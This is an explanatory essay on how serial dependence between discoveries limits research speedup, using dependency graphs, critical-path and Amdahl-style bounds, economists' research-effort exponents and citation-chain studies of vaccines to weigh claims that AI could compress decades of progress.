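# Serial dependence of discoveries and the depth of the technology tree

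## What it means for one discovery to depend on another

Serial dependence means that researchers cannot make some discoveries until they have made others. If research effort increased a thousandfold tomorrow, how much of the next century's progress could researchers make at once, and how much would have to wait for earlier discoveries? Claims that AI will deliver a century of progress in a decade depend on the answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, contains a simple model in which roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort produces that much progress, but the paper also accepts that some experiments have to run one after another.

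Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), uses "serial dependence" for cases where scientists need discovery A before they have the tools or knowledge for discovery B. Amodei, a former biologist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. This is partly why he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He does not count the dependencies, which would require some way of writing them down.

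### A small dependency graph

A dependency graph is a diagram in which each discovery is a point and an arrow joins it to each earlier discovery it uses. The graph has no loops, because nobody can use a discovery that does not exist yet.

Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, an article by the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois, supplies a good case. It traces the computer back to two unlikely ancestors, silk and a glass novelty from the 1850s. Silk weavers in eighteenth-century Lyon began to use punched cards to set the pattern on a loom, which led to the Jacquard loom around 1800. Herman Hollerith's tabulating machines then processed census data on punched cards in 1890. Meanwhile the Geissler tube, a gas-filled piece of glass that glowed in attractive colours, led to neon lighting and also to the thermionic diode of 1904, the device from which the electronics industry grew. Most computers combine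 the two lines. Cut down to eight points, the story looks like this:

| Discovery | Earlier discoveries it uses directly | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Silk weaving | (starting point) | 0 |
| Geissler tube | (starting point) | 0 |
| Punch card | Silk weaving | 1 |
| Neon lighting | Geissler tube | 1 |
| Thermionic diode | Geissler tube | 1 |
| Jacquard loom | Punch card | 2 |
| Tabulating machine | Jacquard loom | 3 |
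| Electronic computer | Tabulating machine, thermionic diode | 4 |

The depth of a result is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependencies leading to it. Two chains lead to the computer, one of four steps from silk and one of two steps from the Geissler tube, so its depth is four. The width of the graph is the size of the largest set of discoveries in which none depends on another. Here the width is three. Different teams could work on the punch card, the diode and neon lighting at the same time, but there would be no discovery left for a fourth team to work on.

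Now suppose each step takes ten years, however many people work on it. One researcher who starts with silk and the Geissler tube and makes the other six discoveries in turn needs sixty years. Two teams need forty, because one can work along the silk chain while the other works on the diode and neon lighting. A thousand teams also need forty, because the chain from silk to the computer is the critical path, the chain that takes longest and so sets the earliest possible finish.

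The critical path need not be the chain with the most steps. If the diode had taken thirty-five years, the short chain through the Geissler tube would have lasted forty-five years and the silk chain only forty, so extra effort on looms would not have brought the computer any sooner. In *Order in Innovation*, a study of the research behind eight vaccines, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) take the word "critical" from operations research, where an event is critical if delaying it delays the whole project. They look for critical events on or near the longest chain of citations, but acknowledge that they cannot prove the events lie there. The diode example shows why, since counting steps does not measure how long they take.

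### Kinds of dependence

An arrow in the graph can stand for several kinds of dependence, and extra effort does not affect them all in the same way.

In mathematics the dependence is logical. A proof uses a lemma, a smaller result that somebody has to prove first. The usual proof that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way is incomplete without Euclid's lemma, which says that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors.

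Instrumental dependence means that a result needs a tool. Weather forecasting needed the telegraph, as Asterisk recounts, because air masses moved faster than any earlier message could travel by land or sea. A forecaster in 1800 who fully understood storms would still have received the observations too late.

Dependence can also be evidential, when scientists need the outcome of one experiment to choose the next one. In drug development, for example, phase 1 trials mainly test for toxicity and phase 3 trials test whether the drug works, and the people planning the later trial need the earlier results to choose a dose. Amodei gives this as a reason to doubt that a century of biology could fit into a single year, because scientists have to run some number of rounds of experiments to learn things that nobody can work out by logic alone.

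A discovery depends materially on another when it needs something that the other makes available. White LED lamps needed a blue diode to complete the spectrum, and a lamp maker who knew this still could not build the lamps until there were blue diodes to buy. Shuji Nakamura produced a blue diode in 1993, and the lamps followed in the early 2000s.

The last kind of dependence is social, because people have to believe a result, or at least think it worth funding, before they build on it. Amodei cites the early work on mRNA vaccines, which had too little support from other scientists for years. Someone looking only at the dates might attribute the long gap between two steps to a missing experiment or instrument.

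Faster or more numerous thinkers directly shorten a logical step, which consists only of thinking. They do much less to shorten a trial whose length depends on how quickly patients fall ill or recover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics. Two fields with dependency graphs of the same shape could therefore gain very different amounts from the same increase in effort.

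### Where the "technology tree" comes from

The popular name for a dependency graph of inventions, "technology tree" or "tech tree", comes from strategy games. Ghys, in *Technology Trees* (2012), finds the first such tree in the 1980 board game *Civilization*. The designer Sid Meier brought the idea to video games with *Sid Meier's Civilization* in 1991. Players spend resources to research one technology, such as bronze working, which unlocks others, such as iron working.

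A technology "tree" is, strictly speaking, a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links have a direction and never form a loop. In a mathematical tree, branches never rejoin, so every point has only one parent, but inventions often have several. The computer in the table has two, and its ancestry runs through separate branches that later join. Some games, such as *Empire Earth*, do keep each line of technology separate, whereas Ghys compares the structure in *Civilization IV* to a vine.

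These diagrams reflect game designers' choices and are not evidence about history. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, wrote the names of about 80 innovations on slips of paper, pinned them to a cork board, joined them with rubber bands, and rearranged them until he liked the result. He told Ghys that players need "a strong sense of deterministic progression". Other designers chose differently. Across the four games that Ghys compared, only about one technology in three also appeared in another game.

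### All of these, or any one of those

The games are more useful for distinguishing AND dependence, where a discovery needs all of its prerequisites, from OR dependence, where any one of them is enough. Histories of science tend to blur the two. In *Civilization IV*, the compass requires both iron working and sailing, while rocketry requires either flight or artillery.

Real discoveries usually combine the two, in that a result may need either everything in one set of prerequisites or everything in another. For example, there were several routes to a COVID-19 vaccine, and any one of them was enough. Moderna and BioNTech used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a viral protein. AstraZeneca used a modified virus to carry a gene into cells, and Novavax used a piece of viral protein. But the mRNA route had several requirements of its own. Ho and colleagues find that these included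 fatty particles to deliver the molecule and chemical changes that stop the immune system from detecting it.

The two kinds of dependence affect depth in opposite ways. If a discovery needs all the members of a set, its depth is one more than that of the deepest member, because the last prerequisite to arrive holds up the rest. If any one of several sets will do, only the shallowest set matters. In symbols, writing *d* for the depth of the shortest route:

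*d*(result) = 1 + the minimum, over all sufficient sets *S*, of the maximum *d*(*a*) for *a* in *S*

The computer's set in the table contains the tabulating machine, at depth three, and the diode, at depth one, which puts the computer at depth four. If engineers could instead have entered everything through switches and cables, and these were available from the start, the second set would contain the diode at depth one and the switches at depth zero, and the computer would need only two steps. This is plausible, because the operators of ENIAC, an American computer of 1945, programmed it with switches and cables, although it read its data from punched cards.

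When a discovery has alternative prerequisites (an OR), the alternatives help only if they avoid the part of the chain that causes the delay. In *Civilization IV*, a chain of nine steps runs from mysticism through philosophy, nationalism, corporations and plastics to robotics. "No robotics without mysticism?" asks Ghys. Players can replace philosophy with divine right, but divine right also requires mysticism.

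### Recorded depth and necessary depth

The recorded depth of a discovery is the number of steps in the route people actually took to reach it, which is four for the route from silk to the computer. Its necessary depth is the number of steps in the shortest route they could have taken, which would be lower if the two-step route through switches and cables really was open. Necessary depth is what matters for the question about a thousandfold increase in effort, because researchers with enough time and people to try many routes do not have to follow their predecessors.

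History records only the routes people took to a discovery, not the ones nobody tried. A complete record of one successful route therefore sets an upper limit on necessary depth, the smallest number of successive steps the discovery requires. Finding a shorter route lowers that limit, but failing to find one proves little. Even where the dependence is purely logical, a recorded step may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that numbers break down into primes in only one way without using Euclid's lemma. A route with fewer steps can also take longer, since two slow steps may take more time than four quick ones.

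Some recorded chains are clearly longer than they had to be. Asterisk traces one from silk to artificial silk, cellophane, Scotch tape in 1930 and then graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists isolated in 2004 using sticky tape. These links are historically real, but physicists could probably have isolated graphene even if no one had ever made silk.

The best evidence on necessary depth comes from societies that made the same discoveries independently. *Civilization IV* requires the alphabet before literature and drama, but Johnson conceded to Ghys that this is wrong, since China had both without an alphabet. One counterexample is enough to remove a dependency from the tree. In *No True Scotland* (2026), the blogger criticalmaas argues for using as many independent cases as possible, including those from premodern and obscure societies, because none of the usual tests for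 which civilisations count as "technological" is defensible. The blogger grants that recent societies may be more informative because they are more like our own. But they are also in the closest contact with one another, so modern science offers few independent cases to compare.

### Historical trees made by hand

Fortier-Dubois has tried to build a technology tree from history. In a description reproduced in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, he writes that the trees in games "optimize for fun, not accuracy". A predecessor of his project was the Knowledge Web, a graph of people and ideas that the science historian James Burke launched in the 2000s. Its app no longer seems to be available. Fortier-Dubois included only practical knowledge that takes some physical form, leaving out people, philosophy and political events. He worked mainly from Wikipedia articles, noting each case in which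 one invention improved on, applied or followed from another.

When Fortier-Dubois wrote about the tree for Asterisk, it ran from stone tools to driverless taxis, with a little over 1,550 technologies joined by some 1,700 connections. In June 2025, the blog (Roughly) Daily quoted a larger count of 1,780 technologies and more than 2,000 connections. Both counts come to about 1.1 connections per technology, which is hardly more than a strict tree would have and far too few to cover everything each invention needed. A computer alone needs wire, insulation, a power supply and a good deal of mathematics. He says many links are still missing, and a missing link may make a chain look shorter than it was.

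Other features of the tree make chains look longer. For example, its connections include inspirations as well as prerequisites. The astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of Samuel Colt's handgun for a camera that photographed the transit of Venus in 1874. Étienne-Jules Marey then built a "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera developed at Thomas Edison's laboratory in 1891. The chain from the revolver to the movie camera has three steps, but an inventor who had never seen a revolver might have found another way to move the film.

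Depth also depends on what the compiler counts as a single step. Fortier-Dubois generally gives a technology its own point if it has its own Wikipedia page, and he leaves out gradual improvements, such as the car models that followed Benz's of 1885. Splitting one invention on a chain into a prototype and a practical version would add a step even though the history is the same, so depths are comparable only between graphs that follow the same rule.

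To keep the diagram readable, he shows only the first of several independent inventions of the same thing, unless the later ones had different consequences, as with the three or four separate inventions of writing. Of his simplifications, this one does the most harm to estimates of necessary depth, because some of the inventions he omits may have been reached by a shorter route.

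## How a chain of dependent steps limits speedup

When the lengths of the steps in a dependency graph are known, two totals set the limits on speedup. The work, *W*, is the time all the steps would take if one researcher did them one after another. The span, *S*, is the time the steps on the critical path take. In the computer example, where each of the six steps takes ten years, the work is 60 years and the span is 40.

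### Bounds on the finishing time

Suppose that *P* equally able researchers share the steps, with one researcher to a step. Together they do at most *P* years of work each year, so they need at least *W*/*P* years. They also need at least *S* years, because nobody can start a step on the critical path before the previous one ends. Therefore:

finishing time ≥ the larger of *W*/*P* and *S*

There is also an upper limit, as long as nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start:

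finishing time ≤ *S* + (*W* − *S*)/*P*

When two teams work towards the computer, these limits are 40 and 50 years, and either can be reached. If one team starts on the punch card at once, the computer takes 40 years. If the teams start with the diode and neon lighting instead, neither is idle, but work on the punch card starts ten years later and the computer takes 50 years.

The upper limit rests on an observation in Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) about computer processors that share a set of tasks. Tracing back from the last step to finish, each time to whichever prerequisite finished last, gives a single chain that reaches back to the beginning. At any moment, either somebody is working on a step in that chain or its next step is ready and waiting for a free researcher. The chain is at most *S* years long, so somebody is working on it for at most *S* years.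 While the chain is waiting, all *P* researchers must be busy elsewhere, so they get through the remaining work at *P* years of work per year.

The limit often overestimates the time needed. *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten units of work, a span of six and two processors. The formula gives a limit of eight units of time, but the tasks take only seven because more of the other work runs alongside the longest chain than the formula assumes.

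The finishing time cannot fall below *S*, so the greatest possible speedup over a single researcher is *W*/*S*. For the computer this is 60/40, or 1.5. One can calculate the ratio for any graph whose steps have known lengths. One can also calculate it for Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, by treating each result as one step.

Adding researchers can even slow the work. Graham proved that when processors take tasks from a fixed priority list, going from two processors to three can lengthen the job by up to a third. The extra processor changes which processors are free at each moment, so an important task can end up waiting behind a long unimportant one, a delay that better scheduling avoids.

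The formulas also assume that the time a step takes doesn't depend on how many other steps are under way. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025), a paper on scheduling parallel programs, lists reasons why real processors depart from a similar bound, including overheating and competition for fast memory. Research steps similarly delay each other when laboratories queue for the same telescope or particle accelerator.

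### The critical path method

Project planners use these ideas in the critical path method, from which Ho and colleagues took the word "critical". Planners list every job, how long it takes and which jobs must come before it. They work forwards from the start to find the earliest date each job can finish, then backwards from the end to find the latest date it can finish without delaying the project. They call the difference between the two dates "float", and the jobs with no float form the critical path.

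The diode could be ready in year 10, but nobody needs it until work on the computer starts in year 30, so it has 20 years of float. If the diode took 35 years instead of 10, it would delay the computer by only five years.

Float also limits what researchers gain by speeding up the critical path. If the punch card, the Jacquard loom and the tabulating machine took two years each, the silk chain would shrink from 40 years to 16. But the computer would not arrive until year 20, because of the chain through the diode. To get the computer sooner, somebody would have to speed up the diode or the computer step itself.

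A planner can do all this because the list of jobs exists before the project begins. Scientists often learn the next step only from the result of the last one, so they have no such list for unfinished research.

### Amdahl's law

The best-known limit on parallel work comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping" that managed data and seemed sequential. If nothing can speed up 40% of a job, the whole job can run at most 2.5 times as fast. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

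His article contained no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. If *s* is the fraction of the work that has to be sequential, then:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*P*)

As *P* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*s*. With *s* equal to *S*/*W*, Amdahl's formula gives the upper limit on finishing time given above. The formula then describes a project in which all side work stops while somebody works on the critical path. For the computer with two teams, it gives a speedup of 1.2, whereas a good schedule achieves 1.5. With unlimited researchers, the formula and a good schedule give the same speedup.

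Gustafson objected that people with bigger computers solve bigger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. The sequential fraction was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and compared the running time with what one processor would have needed for the same enlarged problems.

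A thousand research teams could study a thousand unrelated diseases and produce a thousand times as much as one team in the same period, but no single cure would arrive any sooner. Amodei relies on a similar distinction. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, although the average pace could be the same. These views are consistent if 1,000 years of progress differs from 100 mainly in having more chains of dependent steps, rather than longer ones. If the chains were also ten times as long, 1,000 years in ten would require the same pace at each step as 100 years in one.

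### A chain of twenty links

Suppose a chain has 20 discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. Each discovery takes five years, three of thinking and two of experiment, so the chain takes a century. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare different kinds of help.

If AI makes the thinking 50 times faster, the three years of thinking in each link shrink to 0.06, and each link takes 2.06 years. The chain then takes 41.2 years, a speedup of 2.4. This is Amdahl's law again, with experiments as the 40% of the original time that nothing speeds up. Even if thinking were instantaneous, the experiments would still take 40 years.

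Finishing in ten years would require something else to change. With all 20 links still in place, each could take only half a year, which leaves 0.44 years for an experiment that used to take two. Alternatively, researchers could keep the two-year experiments but do without most of the links. Five links would take 10.3 years, slightly too long, so only four could remain. The necessary depth of the result would then have to be a fifth of its recorded depth, or less. A mixture of the two is less extreme:

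| Change | Links | Thinking per link (years) | Experiment per link (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 20 | 0.06 | 2 | 41.2 |
| Also shorter experiments | 20 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 10 |
| Fewer links instead | 4 | 0.06 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Some of each | 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 10 |

### More copies, faster thought and better choices

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These advantages in number, ability and speed affect a chain of dependent steps in different ways, though forecasts often treat them as one.

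More copies reduce *W*/*P* but not the span. The 20-link chain has no side work, so its work and span are both 100 years, and a million researchers who divide up the steps finish no sooner than one. Suppose the project also includes 900 years of side work, such as building apparatus and checking results, that can be done alongside the chain. One researcher would then need 1,000 years, ten would need between 100 and 190, a hundred would need at most 109, and a million would still need 100.

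Copies might also divide the three years of thinking within a link among themselves. If they can, the link contains several steps, and a graph that showed them separately would have a shorter span.

Faster thought shortens only the thinking part of each link. Amodei's range is 10 to 100 times human speed, and going from the bottom of it to the top cuts the total for the 20-link chain only from 46 years to 40.6.

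Better choices can remove entire links, or failed attempts within a link. Suppose each two-year experiment consists of four half-year trials in a row, and the first three fail. A scientist with good enough judgement to pick the right trial first would need only half a year. Combined with thinking that is 50 times faster, this would shorten the chain to 11.2 years, which is 30 years less than with faster thinking alone.

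How many failed trials a scientist could skip depends on why they fail. If the answer was already implicit in published results, a better reader could have skipped the failures. But if each failure revealed something nobody could have worked out beforehand, the scientist would still need to run the trials.

### Luck and parallel attempts

Extra teams speed up even a single chain of dependent steps when the time a step takes depends on luck, because several teams can attempt the same step and everyone can use the first success.

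Suppose an attempt has a fixed delay of *d* years, for example to grow an animal, followed by a search whose length is random. If success is equally likely at every moment of the search, the search time follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. With an average search of *m* years, the probability that one attempt is still unsuccessful after *t* years of searching is *e*^(−*t*/*m*). The probability that *k* independent attempts are all unsuccessful is *e*^(−*kt*/*m*), the same formula with *m*/*k* in place of *m*. On average, therefore:

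time to the first success = *d* + *m*/*k*

The two-year experiment in each link of the 20-link chain might consist of a fixed half-year delay and a search that takes 1.5 years on average. Ten parallel attempts would then shorten each experiment to 0.65 years and, with fast thinking, the whole chain to 14.2 years. A hundred attempts would shorten the chain to 11.5 years. No number of attempts could shorten it below 11.2 years, because every link would still include the half-year delay.

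The total laboratory time rises mainly because every team has to wait through the delay. One attempt uses an average of two laboratory-years per link, ten use 6.5 and a hundred use 51.5.

These figures are close to the best case. If every laboratory shares the same mistaken idea, the attempts fail together and the extra ones add little. If a search progresses steadily and takes about 1.5 years every time, a hundred attempts finish at almost the same time as one.

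Chance instead delays a discovery that needs several results at once (an AND), because the discovery has to wait for the last of them. If it needs ten results, each with the same half-year delay and 1.5-year average search, the last arrives after nearly five years on average, although each takes only two. Adding up average times along a critical path can therefore give a date that is too early. Making several attempts at each of the ten results would recover much of the lost time.

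### Working ahead

Researchers can also start a step before the previous one is finished, by preparing for every possible outcome. If each step has *b* possible outcomes, *k* unresolved steps have *b*^*k* combinations of outcomes. With two outcomes per step, 10 unresolved steps require 1,024 sets of preparations and 20 require more than a million. With ten outcomes per step, six unresolved steps require a million.

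Working only a few links ahead can require relatively few extra experiments. To complete the 20 links in four rounds, laboratories would have to run five links at once. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, each round needs one version of the first experiment, two of the second, four of the third, eight of the fourth and 16 of the fifth, or 31 in total. The whole chain would take 124 experiments instead of 20, but at 2.06 years per round it would finish in 8.2 years. With ten possible outcomes per experiment, each round would need 11,111 experiments.

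Good predictions reduce the amount of preparation needed, because laboratories can prepare for the most likely outcomes and ignore the rest. If scientists predict each result correctly 90% of the time, a laboratory that prepares only for the predicted results of four unresolved steps will be right about all four about two times in three.

Scientists can work ahead only if they can list the possible outcomes of the earlier experiment, and the most important experiments sometimes produce a result nobody anticipated. The later experiment must also need only information from the earlier one. If it needs an instrument or material that the earlier step produces, it cannot be run until that step is finished. For example, an astronomer can plan observations for a telescope that has not been built, but cannot make them until it exists.

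### The economists' exponent

Economists rarely have a dependency graph to work with. They estimate how research output responds to research effort as a whole, often with an equation from the growth economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes", because researchers duplicate or get in the way of one another's work.

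According to the equation, if effort would otherwise have stayed constant, increasing it a thousandfold cuts the time needed for a given amount of progress by a factor of 1,000^*λ*. The exponent *β* does not affect this factor, because the starting and ending points are the same with or without the increase. Making a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup, so it would require *λ* to be one third.

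Estimates of *λ* fall both above and below that figure. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, and lower in those that covered only rich countries.

Erdil and colleagues' new estimate for the US economy from 1948 to 2014 was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely (their correlation was 0.974) that the 67 years of data carried only about as much information as three independent observations. The data could not rule out a *λ* of zero.

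They had better data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and estimated 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran per day, so the estimate reflects the value of extra experiments more than that of extra researchers. The developers may also have run more tests when progress looked likely, which would bias the estimate.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.2 means that a thousandfold increase in effort would deliver a century of progress in 25 years. The Stockfish figure gives about seven years, and the US economy figure about four days. This range is too wide to establish how much such an increase would speed up progress, and even the US data cover only about a thirtyfold increase in research effort.

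The exponent does include some losses that work and span leave out. The scheduling formulas assume that everyone knows which steps remain and that no two people do the same one. In practice, laboratories duplicate one another's results, and new recruits may be less able than the people already there. Coordination also slows work, among processors as well as people. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do about 1.8 times the work of one, because they would sometimes need the same part of it at once. Losses like these begin with the second researcher, long before a project's duration approaches its span.

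But as long as *λ* is above zero, the equation allows any speed given enough effort, whereas a span sets a minimum time. Extrapolating from a measured exponent is therefore risky. If the project with 1,000 years of work and a span of 100 years follows Amdahl's formula, nine researchers would finish in 200 years. An economist who studied teams of about that size would measure a *λ* of 0.5 and predict that 9,000 researchers could work 32 times as fast as nine. But the 9,000 would take just over 100 years, which is only about twice as fast.

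Jones's equation also represents effort as a single quantity, so 50 researchers and one researcher who thinks 50 times faster can count as the same input. On the 20-link chain, 50 researchers who divide up the steps still take 100 years, while the one faster researcher takes 41.

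## Measuring chains in citation and patent records

Calculating the work and span of a field requires its dependency graph, and no such graph exists for science as a whole. Citations in papers and patents are a partial substitute. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to reconstruct chains of discoveries by asking experts or following citations.

### Chains that experts reconstructed

Project Hindsight was a US Department of Defense study of 20 weapons systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and traced the research behind the improvements. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the study, reported in *Science* in 1967 that the teams had identified about 700 research "events", with 91% classed as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of the events were scientific research done without a practical purpose.

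The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid the IIT Research Institute for a study called TRACES (1968). The study traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder. TRACES identified 341 key events and found that about 70% came from research with no practical mission.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the two teams searched. Hindsight mostly went back about 20 years. TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that basic research was most active 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight therefore left out the period in which TRACES found most of the science. Experts cannot reconstruct a chain longer than the period they agree to search. Both sponsors also had an interest in the answer.

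Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, hoped citations would reduce reliance on judgement. In 1964 Garfield, Irving Sher and Richard Torpie compared two graphs of the history of DNA research. One connected about 40 milestones as Isaac Asimov did in his popular history *The Genetic Code*. The other connected the same milestones by the citations between the scientists' papers. Citations confirmed about 65% of Asimov's connections and added around 30 he had not mentioned. Where the graphs disagreed, either could be wrong, because scientists sometimes use a result without citing it and historians sometimes see an influence that never existed.

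### Main path analysis

A graph of 40,000 papers is too large for a reader to take in, unlike one of 40 milestones. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian (1989) therefore proposed main path analysis, which picks a single chain out of a citation network. They tried it on the same history of DNA research.

The analyst first chooses where the chain should start and end, for example at the oldest and newest papers. A computer then counts how many routes from start to end pass through each citation. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which two routes lead from the start to paper D, a citation joins D to paper E, and two routes lead from E to the end. The citation between D and E therefore lies on 2 × 2 = 4 routes. Finally, the analyst builds the main path by following the citation with the highest count from each paper to the next. A common variant instead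 selects the chain whose counts have the largest sum.

These counts become enormous. In the citation network behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the total for the main path has 68 digits. With so many routes, choosing one is bound to be somewhat arbitrary.

Supporters of main path analysis have mostly justified it by showing that the main path contains papers that experts recognise. But Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Filippin in which the method failed to identify the backbone of semiconductor manufacturing.

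Real citation networks have no known right answer, so Price and Evans built artificial ones that did. They scattered points at random in a square, linked each point to nearby points above it and to its right, and looked for paths from the bottom left corner to the top right. They assumed that information would travel most easily along the diagonal. In networks of about 15,000 points, the main path was on average 4.0 typical spacings from the diagonal, and the longest path, meaning one with as many links as possible, was 5.1 spacings from it. Both methods found roughly the right region without using the points' positions.

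Price and Evans then compared the two methods on 22 real networks, which included physics papers, US patents, Supreme Court decisions and software. In 15 of these, at least 80% of the items on the main path also lay on a longest path. But the share was only 30% in the network for an Ebola vaccine and 5% in the one for a dengue vaccine. A network usually has many longest paths, and Price and Evans recommend examining every item on any of them. They see no advantage in the traditional main path method, which is harder to compute and leaves out many documents that are about as important as those it selects.

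The argument for the longest path relies on an analogy with geometry. A paper near the "diagonal" of a field is central to it, but scientists might still have made the later discoveries without that paper.

### The longest chain and the shortest

The measured length of a chain depends heavily on whether one counts links along the longest or the shortest path. In Price and Evans's artificial networks of 100,000 points, the shortest path between the corners had 90 links on average and the longest had 622.

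Most network research uses the shortest path, because it measures how quickly a message or disease could spread. Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite (2020), in *The Longest Path in the Price Model*, use their own bibliography to explain why the shortest path does not suit citations. They cite a 1965 paper by Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in the study of citations, so the shortest path from their paper to his has one link. But they reread his paper only to check a detail. They had learned most of what they knew about it from later work, including a textbook, and the longest path is more likely to include such intermediate steps.

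*Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (Shi, Tseng and Adamic, 2009) measured the shortest citation paths between papers in a large digital library of computer science. Papers joined by a path were 7.6 links apart on average and 32 at most. These numbers are low partly because authors cite old original papers directly, and one such citation can bypass decades of intermediate work.

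The shortest path through a citation network also differs from necessary depth, because it follows only one prerequisite at each step. In the computer example, it leads through the diode to the Geissler tube in two steps, but the computer also required the tabulating machine. If every citation were a real requirement, the longest path would give the recorded depth, and so an upper limit on the necessary depth.

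A related technique, transitive reduction, removes citations that skip steps. If paper A cites B and C, and B also cites C, it deletes the direct link from A to C because a path through B already connects them. When Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2015) applied it to several citation networks, it removed about 80% of the links between papers in theoretical high-energy physics, but only about 15% of those between US patents. Physics papers seem to cite a paper together with that paper's own sources much more often than patents do.

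Transitive reduction never shortens the longest path, because it removes a direct link only when a longer route joins the same two papers, and the longest path would already follow that route. It therefore makes a network easier to read without correcting its depth. It also cannot distinguish a useful citation from one made out of courtesy. If paper A cites paper C and a longer route also joins them, it deletes the direct link even if A relied heavily on C. It keeps an irrelevant citation if no other route joins the two papers.

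### Eight vaccines traced back from approval

Ho and colleagues used longest paths to study the research behind eight vaccines, drawing on over three million citations. The vaccines cover the three approaches used against COVID-19 and an older one that uses weakened whole viruses. For each vaccine, they started from the document in which a regulator approved it. They collected the papers, patents and clinical trials connected with that document, then the documents those cited, and then followed the citations one step further. Moderna's network contained 62,112 papers, 24,407 patents and 10 clinical trials.

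After these three rounds, they added only citations between documents they already had. The longest chain can still have many more than three links. For example, an approval document might cite both a recent paper and a much older one, and the chain between those two papers can run through dozens of others in the collection. But the networks leave out any document that is more than three citations from the starting documents even by the shortest route, so they cannot be used to determine how far back a vaccine's dependencies go.

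Ho and colleagues give each document *v* a height and a depth. The height, *h*(*v*), is the number of links in the longest chain from the approval back to the document. The depth, *d*(*v*), is the number of links in the longest chain from the document back to the oldest ones, which matches the meaning of depth for discoveries. If *h*_max is the length of the longest chain in the network, then the document's criticality is:

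*c*(*v*) = *h*_max − *h*(*v*) − *d*(*v*)

A document with a criticality of zero lies on a longest chain, and one with a criticality of three lies on a chain that is three links shorter. The name is confusing, because the most critical documents have the lowest criticality. Applied to the computer example, with the computer in place of the approved vaccine, the formula gives:

| Discovery | Height | Depth | Criticality |
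|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computer | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tabulating machine | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Jacquard loom | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Punch card | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Silk weaving | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermionic diode | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Geissler tube | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neon lighting drops out, because the computer does not depend on it.

In Moderna's network, the longest chains run back from the US emergency authorisation of December 2020 through the clinical trials to experiments from 2012 and 2013 with mRNA vaccines against influenza. They also include research on the fatty particles and chemical changes that the mRNA route required, such as a 2005 paper on modified RNA. The oldest work that Ho and colleagues pick out dates from 1987 to 2001 and concerns how cells process and modify their own RNA. One of these papers is about RNA splicing in yeast. Experts asked to list the important steps might well have left it out,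 because it has no obvious connection with vaccines.

To check the method, Ho and colleagues looked up documents from three specialist reviews of mRNA vaccine research and found 352 of them in the two mRNA networks. In the Pfizer/BioNTech network, a typical document from the reviews lay on a chain about 14% shorter than the longest (median criticality 0.142), while a typical document among the rest lay on a chain about half as long as the longest (median 0.504).

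This is good evidence that long chains pass through the research that specialists consider important, but much weaker evidence that the research was a bottleneck. Many of the documents far from the longest chain were clinical studies of how common other diseases are, which a review of mRNA vaccines would leave out anyway. Reviews also favour well-known papers, and a paper with many citations has more chances to lie on a long chain. Showing that a paper was a bottleneck would require evidence that the vaccine would have arrived later without it.

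### Days per step

Ho and colleagues also measured the time between successive documents on the longest chains. For the smallpox vaccine Imvanex, each step took between 50 and 1,300 days among the early critical papers and about a year among those closer to approval. The later steps were faster in all eight networks. They suggest this was because more people were working towards a clearer goal by then.

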